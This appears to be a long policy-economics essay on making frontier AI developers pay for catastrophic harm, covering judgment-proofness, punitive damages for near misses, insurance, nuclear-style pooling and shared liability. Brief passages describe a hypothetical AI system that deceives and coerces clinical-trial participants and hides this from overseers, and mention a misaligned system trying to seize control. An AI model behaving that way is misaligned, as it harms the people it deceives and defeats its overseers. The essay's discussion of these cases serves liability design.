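Some of the charges that would stop a race exceed the assets of the companies that would have to pay them. A party is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it owes. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that people have too little incentive to prevent harm larger than they can pay for. A person who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, and so has no more reason to avoid the larger accident than the smaller one. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100m in assets considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Because the company can lose no more than $100m, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running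 it safely.

### A cap that no legislature chose

If a developer owns assets worth *A* and the law charges *L*(*h*) for harm *h*, the developer pays the smaller of the two:

payment = min(*L*(*h*), *A*).

Bankruptcy therefore makes every schedule flat from *A* upward. For example, a developer with $500bn that causes a catastrophe with $5tn of harm (the figures are invented) owes $5tn under a linear schedule. It owes about $3,500tn under the convex schedule used earlier, which has an exponent of 1.5 and a charge equal to the harm at $10m. It pays $500bn in both cases. A steeper charge can still affect how the developer treats accidents it can afford, which is the idea behind punitive damages for smaller harms.

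Suppose the catastrophe has probability *p* each year, and a precaution that costs *c* a year lowers that probability by *d*. The precaution cuts the developer's expected payment by *dA*, so a risk-neutral developer takes it only if

*A* > *c*/*d*.

This condition does not depend on the size of the harm. If the catastrophe did $50tn of damage instead of $5tn, the precaution would be worth ten times as much to society but no more to the developer.

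If the precaution cuts the yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, then *d* is 1 in 20,000 and the reduction is worth $250m a year to society.

| Developer's assets | Most it pays per year to halve the risk |
|---|---|
| $20bn | $1m |
| $500bn | $25m |
| $2tn | $100m |
| $5tn or more | $250m |

If the precaution costs $100m a year, only a developer with at least $2tn takes it. Smaller developers don't, and society forgoes a net gain of $150m a year.

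As under a statutory cap, the developer has no reason to limit the damage from a catastrophe that would cost it the maximum anyway. A system that kept the damage to $1tn would be worth up to $400m a year to society but nothing to the developer, which is worth only $500bn.

The same developer also deploys too much. The catastrophe's expected cost to society is $500m a year, of which the developer bears $50m. If running the system earns $200m a year and benefits nobody else, the developer still expects to profit by $150m a year under strict liability, even though running the system makes society $300m a year poorer on average.

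Losses from one accident weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the next. If an earlier accident has already cost the developer $300bn, it has $200bn left to lose and will pay only $10m a year to halve the risk of another.

Negligence gives a developer somewhat more reason to take the precaution than strict liability does. If due care includes the precaution, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a catastrophe, so it saves the whole expected payment *pA*, rather than the *dA* it would save under strict liability. The asset threshold falls to *c*/*p*, or $1tn. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads injurers to take proper care at some asset levels below the harm where strict liability would leave them too careless.

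That model treats care as effort, not money. Victims can't collect money that a firm has already spent on care, so care costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than its price. Because the catastrophe is so unlikely, this correction lowers the $2tn threshold by only about $100m. It can matter more in other cases. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that the ranking of the two rules can reverse when care costs money.

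### What a developer has to lose

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier developers could pay $20bn, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were less clear cases, because they might have raised the money from investors unless the disaster had scared them off. Investors valued OpenAI at $300bn in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5bn the year before.

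But a catastrophe could do far more than $20bn of damage. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses two reference points: Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Friedman thinks no AI company could pay for harm on this scale. That is surely right about the pandemic, since $500bn would cover about 3% of its cost, but the largest listed companies might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina.

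*A* is hard to estimate for a company that is worth far more than its net assets. Most of a young AI company's value lies in profits that investors expect it to earn years from now. If a judgment bankrupts the company, its owners lose those profits along with the cash and computers, whether the business closes or its creditors take it over. *A* in the formula should therefore be closer to the company's market value than to its net assets, a correction Trout credits to the economists Evans and Gilpatric. With this correction, a developer with net assets of $500bn and a market value of $3tn would take the $100m precaution after all, while one with a market value of $1tn would pay at most $50m and still decline it.

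The owners may lose much more than the victims receive. Creditors who take over a healthy business also get its future profits, but those profits no longer exist if the catastrophe has driven away the customers and led the government to ban the product. Some of the company's know-how is also in the heads of its staff, who can join a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. So a high market value may give a developer good reason to be careful and still leave victims with very little.

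Market value can also overstate what the owners stand to lose. A government may rescue a developer it considers too important to fail, as governments rescued banks in 2008, and owners who expect a rescue have less at risk.

### Whether ruin counts for more than its price

The formula assumes that a firm's ruin is exactly as bad as losing a sum equal to the firm's value. That is about right for a shareholder with a small stake in each of a thousand companies, but a founder whose fortune and reputation depend on one company may care much more. In the example, the managers of the $500bn developer would spend $100m a year to halve the risk only if they considered ruin at least four times as bad as losing $500bn, which isn't an absurd multiple for a founder.

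Companies can also fail for reasons other than liability, and fear of those failures can make them less careful. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, firms that mainly fear ruin from liability may take more care than society would want, while those that mainly fear ruin from poor profits take less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. Suppose the precaution also delays a release, and the delay raises the yearly chance of commercial failure by 1 in 1,000, twenty times as much as the precaution reduces the chance of catastrophe. Managers who cared only about the company's survival would skip the precaution, and a greater fear of ruin would make them more determined to skip it. Trout thinks this describes many AI start-ups, which lose money quickly and need growth to keep their investors.

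Managers may also discount a rare disaster because they don't expect to be there when it happens. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, someone who runs the company for five years has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing it. People often round such small probabilities down to zero, and Trout expects this mistake to be common in a young industry that has never had a catastrophe.

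For these reasons, Trout concludes that competition and overconfidence distort safety decisions at the big developers more than judgment-proofness does. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident. The guess is plausible, but it doesn't show that judgment-proofness is unimportant. By the formula, putting another $80bn at risk would add only $4m a year to what a developer pays to halve the risk in the example, which nobody outside the company would notice. The gap between what a developer can pay and $5tn is many times larger than $80bn.

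The earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the related claim that raising a developer's maximum liability far above $200bn would probably make it deploy less without making it more careful. In the example, a developer with $200bn at stake would pay up to $10m a year to halve the risk, so the claim holds only if no precaution that halves the risk costs between $10m and $250m. Trout gives no data on the cost of such precautions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and both papers recommend compulsory insurance, although the 2025 paper plays down the usual argument for it.

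### Small oil producers in Texas

Oil and gas drilling provides a real-world test of the theory, because thousands of companies do the same hazardous work but have very different amounts of assets. Wells can explode or release toxic gas, and they can pollute groundwater if their owners don't plug them when production ends. In 2012 nearly 5,000 companies produced oil or gas in Texas, and the vast majority had less than $2m in annual revenue. A company of that size could sell its oil and go bankrupt, leaving the state to pay for the clean-up.

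Texas began to require bonds from some producers in 1991 and from all of them in 2001. A producer could deposit assets with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay, up to a fixed amount, for environmental costs the producer leaves behind in bankruptcy. Insurers charge more for producers with weak finances or poor safety records, so a producer pays in advance for part of the risk it creates.

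Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, measured the effect of the rule by using the fact that producers came under it in different months. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when it had first applied for one, perhaps decades earlier. The timing therefore had little to do with how safely a producer drilled. This let Boomhower separate the effect of the bonds from other changes that year, such as a change in the oil price, that could distort a simple comparison of the years before and after 2001.

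About 6% of producers left the market immediately, almost 70% above the usual rate. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Of those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20%, which produce most of the oil, did not change theirs. Far fewer companies abandoned wells without plugging them, and blowouts and violations of water-protection rules also fell substantially.

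*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, adds that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that water-protection violations fell noticeably among small drillers from the two years before the rule to the two years after, and hardly changed among large ones.

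The contrast between large and small firms is the best evidence here for the judgment-proof problem. A large driller could already pay for its accidents, so a bond gave it little new reason to take care. The exits alone would be weaker evidence, since a small company might leave because it can't afford the premium, however safely it drills. That explanation is less likely because the companies that left had poor records and blowouts fell.

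The Texas figures make it hard to tell how much individual drillers improved, because some of the worst drillers left while some of those that remained may have become more careful. Boomhower notes that if insurers can't observe how careful a driller is, a bond affects which firms drill but doesn't make them drill more carefully.

### Hazards that move to smaller firms

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Boomhower describes several ways, such as staying small, hiring small contractors for the dangerous work, dissolving the company before the claims arrive, and borrowing from lenders who must get their money back before accident victims do.

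In a 1990 study, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs that companies shift dangerous work to small firms to avoid liability. A company that expects cancer claims in twenty years has good reason to let a small contractor handle the chemicals. During the 1970s, American courts and regulators became more aggressive about hazards whose harm takes years to appear, such as workplace carcinogens. By Boomhower's account, Ringleb and Wiggins argue that the number of small firms in dangerous industries rose over the same period. A later study by Alberini and Austin compared toxic releases across American states and found fewer accidents under strict liability than under negligence, except among the smallest firms.

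Both studies compare different industries, states or sizes of firm, and Boomhower warns that such groups may differ in ways unrelated to liability. Small firms, for example, may have more accidents because they are less experienced. The studies fit the theory, but the Texas evidence is much stronger.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a recent study of American oil and gas wells, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find that owners often sell their wells, especially those that earn little, and that these low-earning wells are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produces about as much as before but is less likely to be plugged. A buyer that may go bankrupt before it has to plug a well can offer a higher price than one that will have to pay for the plugging.

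Frontier AI developers can't easily stay small, because training a frontier model costs too much, but they can separate the dangerous part of the business from the valuable part. If a $500bn developer puts its riskiest system into a subsidiary with $20bn, and courts do not hold the parent liable, the most the developer will pay to halve the risk falls from $25m a year to $1m. The developer could also license the system to a start-up, or sell an old model that earns little but still needs someone to fix its security flaws and watch for misuse. A law that covers only the company running the model would reward such arrangements.

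A firm's size matters only relative to the harm it could do, so the Texas results don't show that big firms are safe. In a routine accident, a frontier developer resembles the large drillers, which could pay and hardly reacted to the rule. In a $5tn catastrophe, a developer with $500bn can pay a tenth of the damage, like a driller with $200,000 that causes $2m of pollution. Texas could also let its riskiest producers close because larger ones took over the work and could pay for their accidents. No company that took over a frontier developer's work could pay for a $5tn catastrophe. A Texas-style bond would also help little, since $20bn of insurance would cover 0.4% of the harm.

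## Charging before the catastrophe: near misses, insurance and rivals

A company with $500bn can't pay for a $5tn catastrophe. But if the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $500m a year, which the company could easily pay. A state that wants developers to take such a risk seriously could try to collect the expected cost in advance, either through damages for smaller accidents or through insurance premiums. It could also make a developer's rivals pay whatever the developer can't.

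### Paying for an accident that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a new use for punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, its developer would compensate the victims and also pay for having risked the catastrophe.

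In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn, so each participant receives another $20m.

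This award is large enough only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200m for a $2bn risk. A near miss is an accident that the developer can pay for but that could have been a catastrophe. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award must be. Suppose the $5tn catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and near misses have a 1 in 100 chance (these figures, and any below without a source, are invented). The developer pays in only one year out of a hundred, so it must pay an extra $50bn for each near miss to cover $500m of expected harm a year.

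### Weil's formula

In an earlier forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that each victim, or plaintiff, receives:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm the developer could never pay for. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay when it took the risk. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of accident is related to the catastrophe, and it equals 1 if there is only one kind of accident.

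If each near miss does $1bn of damage, *C*<sub>T</sub> is $10m a year and *N* is $500m, and the formula gives the same $50bn. The table shows how the award changes with the developer's precautions.

| What the precaution does | Extra damages for each near miss | Expected extra damages per year | Expected compensation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50bn | $500m | $10m |
| Halves the chance of a near miss | $100bn | $500m | $5m |
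| Halves the chance of the catastrophe | $25bn | $250m | $10m |
| Halves both | $50bn | $250m | $5m |

A developer that only prevents near misses saves $5m a year in compensation and nothing in punitive damages, while one that halves the chance of the catastrophe saves $250m. With a fixed charge of $50bn per near miss, a developer would instead save $250m by preventing half of the near misses and nothing by making the catastrophe less likely.

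One of Weil's suggestions for applying the formula would undo this. *C*<sub>T</sub> should be the expected harm, but he suggests that a court add up the harm the system has actually done, which he expects to be easy because a developer will withdraw a system that fails. In the example, the court would divide by $1bn instead of $10m, so the extra charge, paid once in a hundred years, would be $500m, a hundredth of the right amount.

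The last fraction raises the charge for accidents whose prevention would do more to reduce the catastrophic risk, and lowers it for the others. *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average over all the harms that the developer could pay for. Suppose a system can deceive patients, with an *E*<sub>P</sub> of 1, or miscalculate their expenses, with an *E*<sub>P</sub> of 0.2, and each kind of accident does the same expected harm. The average is then 0.6. If the extra charge for either accident would be $50bn without the fraction, it becomes about $83bn for the deception and $17bn for the miscalculation.

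### Objections to charging for near misses

The scheme works only if near misses are reasonably likely. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, interviewer Daniel Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible harm and get away with it. Weil replied that a misaligned system, one with goals its developer didn't intend, might instead be short-sighted, pursue only a narrow task, or try to seize control and fail. He added that developers will take care if they expect to pay for near misses, even if none happen.

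The prospect of an award helps only if the developer could pay it. The award grows as near misses get rarer, and when the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, the award equals the $500bn developer's entire assets. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that developer expects to pay at most $50m a year for a $500m risk. A developer with $20bn reaches its limit when the chance is 1 in 40. Weil accepts that other policies would be needed where developers can count on near misses being rare.

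Developers may also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system not to lie in clinical trials while it remains willing to lie elsewhere. Weil, who raises this problem, counters it with a formula that increases the award as near misses become rarer, but only up to the value of the developer's assets. A developer that cut the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, would still save $450m a year in punitive damages.

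A jury also has to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Weil suggests testing whether the system can cause particular kinds of catastrophe and how likely it is to do so. Experts would testify about what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time, without raising the estimate merely because an accident followed. He argues that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, and that a jury, unlike a regulator writing rules in advance, has seen how the system failed.

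Those are good points, but a jury needs a more exact answer than a regulator does. A regulator deciding whether to require a $100m precaution that halves the risk of the $5tn catastrophe only has to know whether the yearly probability is above 1 in 25,000. A jury has to estimate the probability itself, and the award is proportional to its estimate. Weil says juries can be imprecise if they aren't biased in one direction, but that is hard to achieve when experts disagree by factors of ten. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and half of all juries put it at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in 100,000. Their awards average about $250bn, five times the right amount, even though every jury is wrong by the same factor of ten.

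Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers learn little from such damages about which precautions would lower them, so a developer may find good lawyers a safer investment than good engineering. A developer with $50bn at stake in one trial would certainly hire good lawyers, but whether it also invested in good engineering would depend on how well juries could tell a careful developer from a careless one.

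### What American law allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Most AI accidents will involve neither, or the victim won't be able to prove it. State courts could drop this requirement, but Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to. Economists have long argued that damages should rise when a defendant often escapes paying, whether or not it was malicious, but courts haven't adopted that idea.

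The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution sets a further limit. In State Farm (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $50bn award is 50 times.

A constitutional limit of nine times would bring back the fault that the formula was meant to avoid. It would cap the extra damages for a $1bn near miss at $9bn. A developer that halved the chance of the catastrophe would lower the formula's result from $50bn to $25bn, but it would still owe $9bn and so save nothing. It would save $45m a year if it instead halved the chance of near misses.

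Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In TXO (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in a 2007 case against Philip Morris, the Court held that a jury can't punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside a lawsuit over a near miss, so this rule may be a more serious obstacle than the limit on the ratio.

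Weil thinks a statute would solve part of the problem, because it would give developers the fair warning that the Constitution protects. A state legislature could also remove the malice requirement. But he concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability, and that many state legislators are wary of the technology lobby. He is more hopeful about a time when voters want action on AI and a charge for harm seems mild compared with a ban.

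Legislation could also reduce the windfall to someone who is awarded $20m for a $100,000 injury. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This wouldn't weaken the incentive, since the developer pays the same amount whoever receives it.

### Turning a rare loss into a yearly bill

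An insurer collects premiums every year, whether or not there has been a near miss. To cover the whole $5tn, it would have to charge at least $500m a year. If the developer took the $100m precaution that halves the risk, a well-informed insurer could charge $250m, leaving the developer $150m better off after paying for the precaution. Without insurance, the developer turns the precaution down, because spending the $100m would save it only $25m. The law would have to require the insurance, because most of the cover protects other people and the developer wouldn't buy it voluntarily.

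The result depends on the insurer noticing the precaution. If the premium is $500m either way, a fully insured developer saves nothing by taking the precaution and has less reason to take it than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the example, the premium has to fall by at least 40% of the reduction in expected harm before the developer buys the precaution.

Insurance also gives insurers a say in whether a model is released, and they may be less optimistic than the developer's managers. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only after persuading an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to put up the money. Weil expects insurers to be cautious because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

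Insurers don't seem especially cautious about AI so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Most cover for AI agents is unintended. Older cyber and liability policies don't mention AI, so insurers carry the risk without charging for it, though some have begun to exclude it.

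The larger difficulty is that nobody sells a $5tn policy. Weil understands that policies tend to stop at around $10bn. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they work together. The catastrophe would account for only $1m of the yearly premium on a $10bn policy. Halving its probability would save the developer $0.5m, so the premium would give the developer almost no reason to prevent it. Insurance can still help if the insurer demands precautions against accidents of a few billion dollars and those precautions also prevent larger ones. Weil's scheme also relies on precautions against smaller accidents preventing larger ones.

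Some of the reasons for low limits will be hard to remove. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges risks by criteria that include whether the largest possible loss is bounded and whether both sides can accept the premium. Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one model could therefore produce thousands of claims in a day. Trout and colleagues add that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

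### When insurers improve safety

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks why the outcomes differ.

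Trout's first condition is that something other than insurance must be making companies careless, because insurance can't improve on incentives that already work. Companies already have good reason to prevent small, frequent accidents that hurt their own customers, so the moral hazard of insuring those accidents may outweigh any benefit. Insurers can do more about rare, large accidents that hurt strangers, but little about deliberate attacks by the policyholder, which insurance doesn't cover.

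The insurer must also gain from making its customers safer, because inspections and safety research cost money. If an insurer pays for research that makes every AI model safer, its competitors benefit without paying. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A monopoly could overcharge, but the developers would own the mutual, so any excess premiums would still belong to them.

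This insurer wouldn't appear on its own, so Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to carry insurance with high limits. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer buying a policy from its own captive would only be moving money between its accounts. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low limits would work worse. It would mostly cover routine accidents, which developers need little extra incentive to prevent, and leave out catastrophes, for which they need more.

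Most of this argument is theoretical, and the case for a monopoly goes well beyond what the car insurers' example supports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also has several authors who, like Trout, work for insurers. But the proposal for a mutual has one real precedent, in nuclear power.

### Nuclear power's layers

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to have cover up to that limit. The cover comes in three layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, insurers pay the first $500m and the nuclear industry jointly pays up to about $15.8bn more. The government stands behind the rest. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident whose costs exceed the first. Each of the country's nearly one hundred large reactors has the same maximum share, about $166m, whoever caused the accident.

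This is a good way to raise money for victims but a weak incentive for care. Above the first $500m, an operator whose reactor causes the accident owes about 1% of the damage for that reactor, the same share that every operator owes for each of its reactors. It also loses the reactor, which is probably a much stronger reason to be careful. The fees that operators once paid for the government's promise to cover larger losses did little for safety either. Trout points out that the government charged a fixed rate on a plant's maximum power output, so operators paid as much for a safer plant as for a dangerous one of the same size.

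The improvement in safety seems to have come more from inspections. Trout's earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on insurance for harm to outsiders, sends specialised engineers to plants and shares their recommendations. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one utility didn't act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes this system to insurance, peer pressure, public distrust of the whole industry and the constant threat of stricter rules. Federal safety rules also became much stricter over the same decades,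 so the record can't show how much the insurers contributed.

Trout would apply the model to AI, making liability strict, limited, and exclusive to the developer. The limit would keep premiums affordable. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so requiring insurance up to a limit well above its assets would put more money at stake. This works for a start-up with $2bn that has to buy $20bn of cover, but not for a developer with $500bn, because no insurer will sell it a policy larger than its assets.

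Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators knew how to make a nuclear plant safe, so liability only had to compensate victims, whereas nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, and a developer with limited liability would have less reason to find out. Price-Anderson's record supports Weil on this point, because its layers of coverage did little to reward an operator for safety. But it also suggests that companies forced to share losses can build a strong inspection system. Weil's near-miss damages would not give them one.

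### The state as insurer

If private insurers can't cover a $5tn catastrophe, the state could charge the premium itself. Under Trout's proposal, every frontier developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of disasters the model might cause. In return, the government would cover those losses. If the expected loss were $500m a year, the fee could in principle be the same amount, and halving the risk would save the developer $250m a year, as it would with perfect insurance.

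The government would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents then do best by being honest if they expect most others to be honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the programme could ignore its answers when setting its own fee. The developer could then still gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks, which is one reason Trout wants most respondents to be independent experts.

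However, Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answer would have the same flaw as the nuclear fees, since a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. To avoid this, the survey would need a separate question about each developer, and outside experts may not know enough about a developer's precautions to answer it.

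*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. Trout answers that the public already bears these losses, because no government can credibly promise to ignore the victims of a major disaster. On Trout's view, a fee at least makes developers pay for that protection. This is right if the fee is close to the expected harm, but if lobbying cut it to a tenth of that, the programme would mostly be a subsidy.

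### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the insurance guaranty associations that American states use when an insurer fails. The other insurers in the state must belong to the association and pay the failed insurer's outstanding claims, usually up to a limit.

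Suppose there are five developers with $500bn each, and one of them causes the $5tn catastrophe. Victims can now collect $2.5tn instead of $500bn, but paying that would bankrupt all five developers and still leave half of the harm uncompensated. When an insurer fails, the unpaid claims are usually small compared with what the rest of the industry owns.

Friedman expects developers to watch one another, since each could lose money through another's mistake. The $100m precaution shows how this might work. Halving one developer's risk saves that developer $25m a year, which isn't enough for it to act alone. Under shared liability, it also saves each of the four rivals $25m, for a total of $125m. If all five paid $20m each, they would cover the cost and all would gain. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and if one refused to contribute, the savings of the other four would only just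 cover the cost.

Companies have more reason to cooperate on safety tools that every developer can use. If $100m of research halved the risk at all five companies, each would save $125m, so one company could gain even if it paid for all the research itself. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects companies to develop and share such tools, and perhaps to insure themselves through mutuals, as large American law firms do.

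### Careful firms, careless firms and collusion

Under this scheme, a developer with perfectly safe systems still expects to lose $200m a year to the mistakes of its four rivals. Friedman replies that riskier developers would owe larger shares. If the catastrophe did $1tn of harm, the four rivals would owe $500bn between them. If one was half as risky as each of the others, it would pay about $71bn and they would pay about $143bn each. This is fairer, and it rewards care. But in the $5tn catastrophe every developer loses everything it has, so the shares make no difference.

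The shares also have to reflect each developer's precautions. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, similar to the one that sets American banks' payments for deposit insurance. These inputs mainly measure how big a developer is. A developer that spent $100m on precautions would owe as much as before, unless the formula also counted audits or test results.

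Another objection is that the scheme doesn't raise the careless developer's own charge. The developer loses $500bn either way, so it still gains only $25m by halving its risk. Friedman replies that the public already bears the cost of this carelessness, and that the scheme moves the cost to rivals who have the knowledge and motive to object. That is a fair answer if the rivals can act on their objections, but they would need an agreement or a law to do so, because the scheme gives them no power to inspect a competitor or stop a release.

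Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, but considers making them pay earlier if the developer's collapse would set back safety work. This would weaken that developer's incentive to reduce risk. If its rivals paid for everything above $200bn, halving the risk would save it $10m a year instead of $25m. Friedman suggests cutting off the developer's government grants and treating the rivals' payments as loans. Full repayment would restore the lost incentive, but a developer that could repay $300bn would have had little need for its rivals' help.

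Friedman also claims that shared liability would calm the race between developers. In Tan's model of preemption, it could intensify the race, because a loss that falls equally on both players cancels out. In the example for that model, a $100bn charge on the leader alone tripled the value at which a racing player deploys, to $37.5bn. If the follower pays the same $100bn, the threshold drops back to $12.5bn. If a rival's catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, that developer has little to lose by risking one of its own. Limiting what rivals pay, as Price-Anderson does, would keep more of the deterrent, but victims would receive less.

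Developers that monitor each other may also find it easier to collude. A company that checks a rival's safety might learn what the rival is building, when it plans to release it and how much it spends. That information would help the two agree to raise prices or keep out a newcomer. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive under American antitrust law, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman also suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt, but this could also protect collusion that companies present as safety work.

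One way to limit this danger is to copy the nuclear industry's institute, whose own staff can inspect a plant without giving a competitor's managers access to it. A similar body for AI could report safety failures to a developer's board and to the government while keeping release dates and prices secret. But nuclear operators competed little with one another, since most sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers sell to the same customers, and each might welcome a safety report that delayed a rival's next model.

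## Strict liability and negligence for frontier developers

Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for harm it causes even if it took proper care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. The choice between these rules is separate from near-miss damages, insurance and shared liability, which change how much a developer may have to pay. Legal scholars disagree about which rule suits frontier AI, and American lawmakers have drafted bills of both kinds.

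### A step in care instead of harm

A cap or a threshold makes the charge jump or flatten as harm grows. Under negligence, a developer owes damages if it takes less than the required care and nothing otherwise, so the charge drops to zero when care reaches that level. In the three-level example from the start, where an accident costs $100m, a $2m safety programme saves the developer $4m under strict liability with full damages, and $10m under negligence if the required care is set at $2m.

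Negligence rewards care more than strict liability does, so it can work even when victims recover too little for strict liability to work. But it also requires victims to prove fault. Let *r* again be the fraction of the harm that victims recover, and *f* the probability that the victims of a careless developer can prove it was careless. Under negligence, a developer that takes no precautions expects to pay $10*rf* million, so it spends the $2m on precautions if *rf* is above 0.2. Under strict liability, it does so only if *r* is above 0.5, whatever *f* is.

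| Share of the harm that victims recover | Does strict liability make the developer spend $2m? | Chance of proving fault above which negligence does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 20% |
| 60% | Yes | 33% |
| 40% | No | 50% |
| 25% | No | 80% |
| 15% | No | Never |

If victims recover 40% of their losses and can always prove fault, only negligence gives the developer a financial reason to run the safety programme. Without the programme, it would expect to pay $4m in damages under negligence, twice what the programme costs. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $4m without the programme and $4.4m with it, including the programme's cost. If victims recover 60% but can prove fault in only 30% of cases, the developer has that reason only under strict liability, because the expected charge under negligence is $1.8m, slightly less than the $2m cost of the programme.

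Courts can also blame a developer that was careful. If they do so with probability *e*, the developer takes the precautions when

*r*(10*f* − 6*e*) > 2.

Setting *f* and *e* both to 1 gives the condition for strict liability, which is equivalent to negligence when the court finds every developer at fault. Suppose victims recover 60%. A court that blames 80% of careless developers and 20% of careful ones gives the developer enough reason to spend the $2m. A court that blames 50% of careless developers and 40% of careful ones does not, although strict liability would. Negligence therefore gives developers a weaker incentive than strict liability when the court can barely tell careless developers from careful ones.

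### Harm that care would not have prevented

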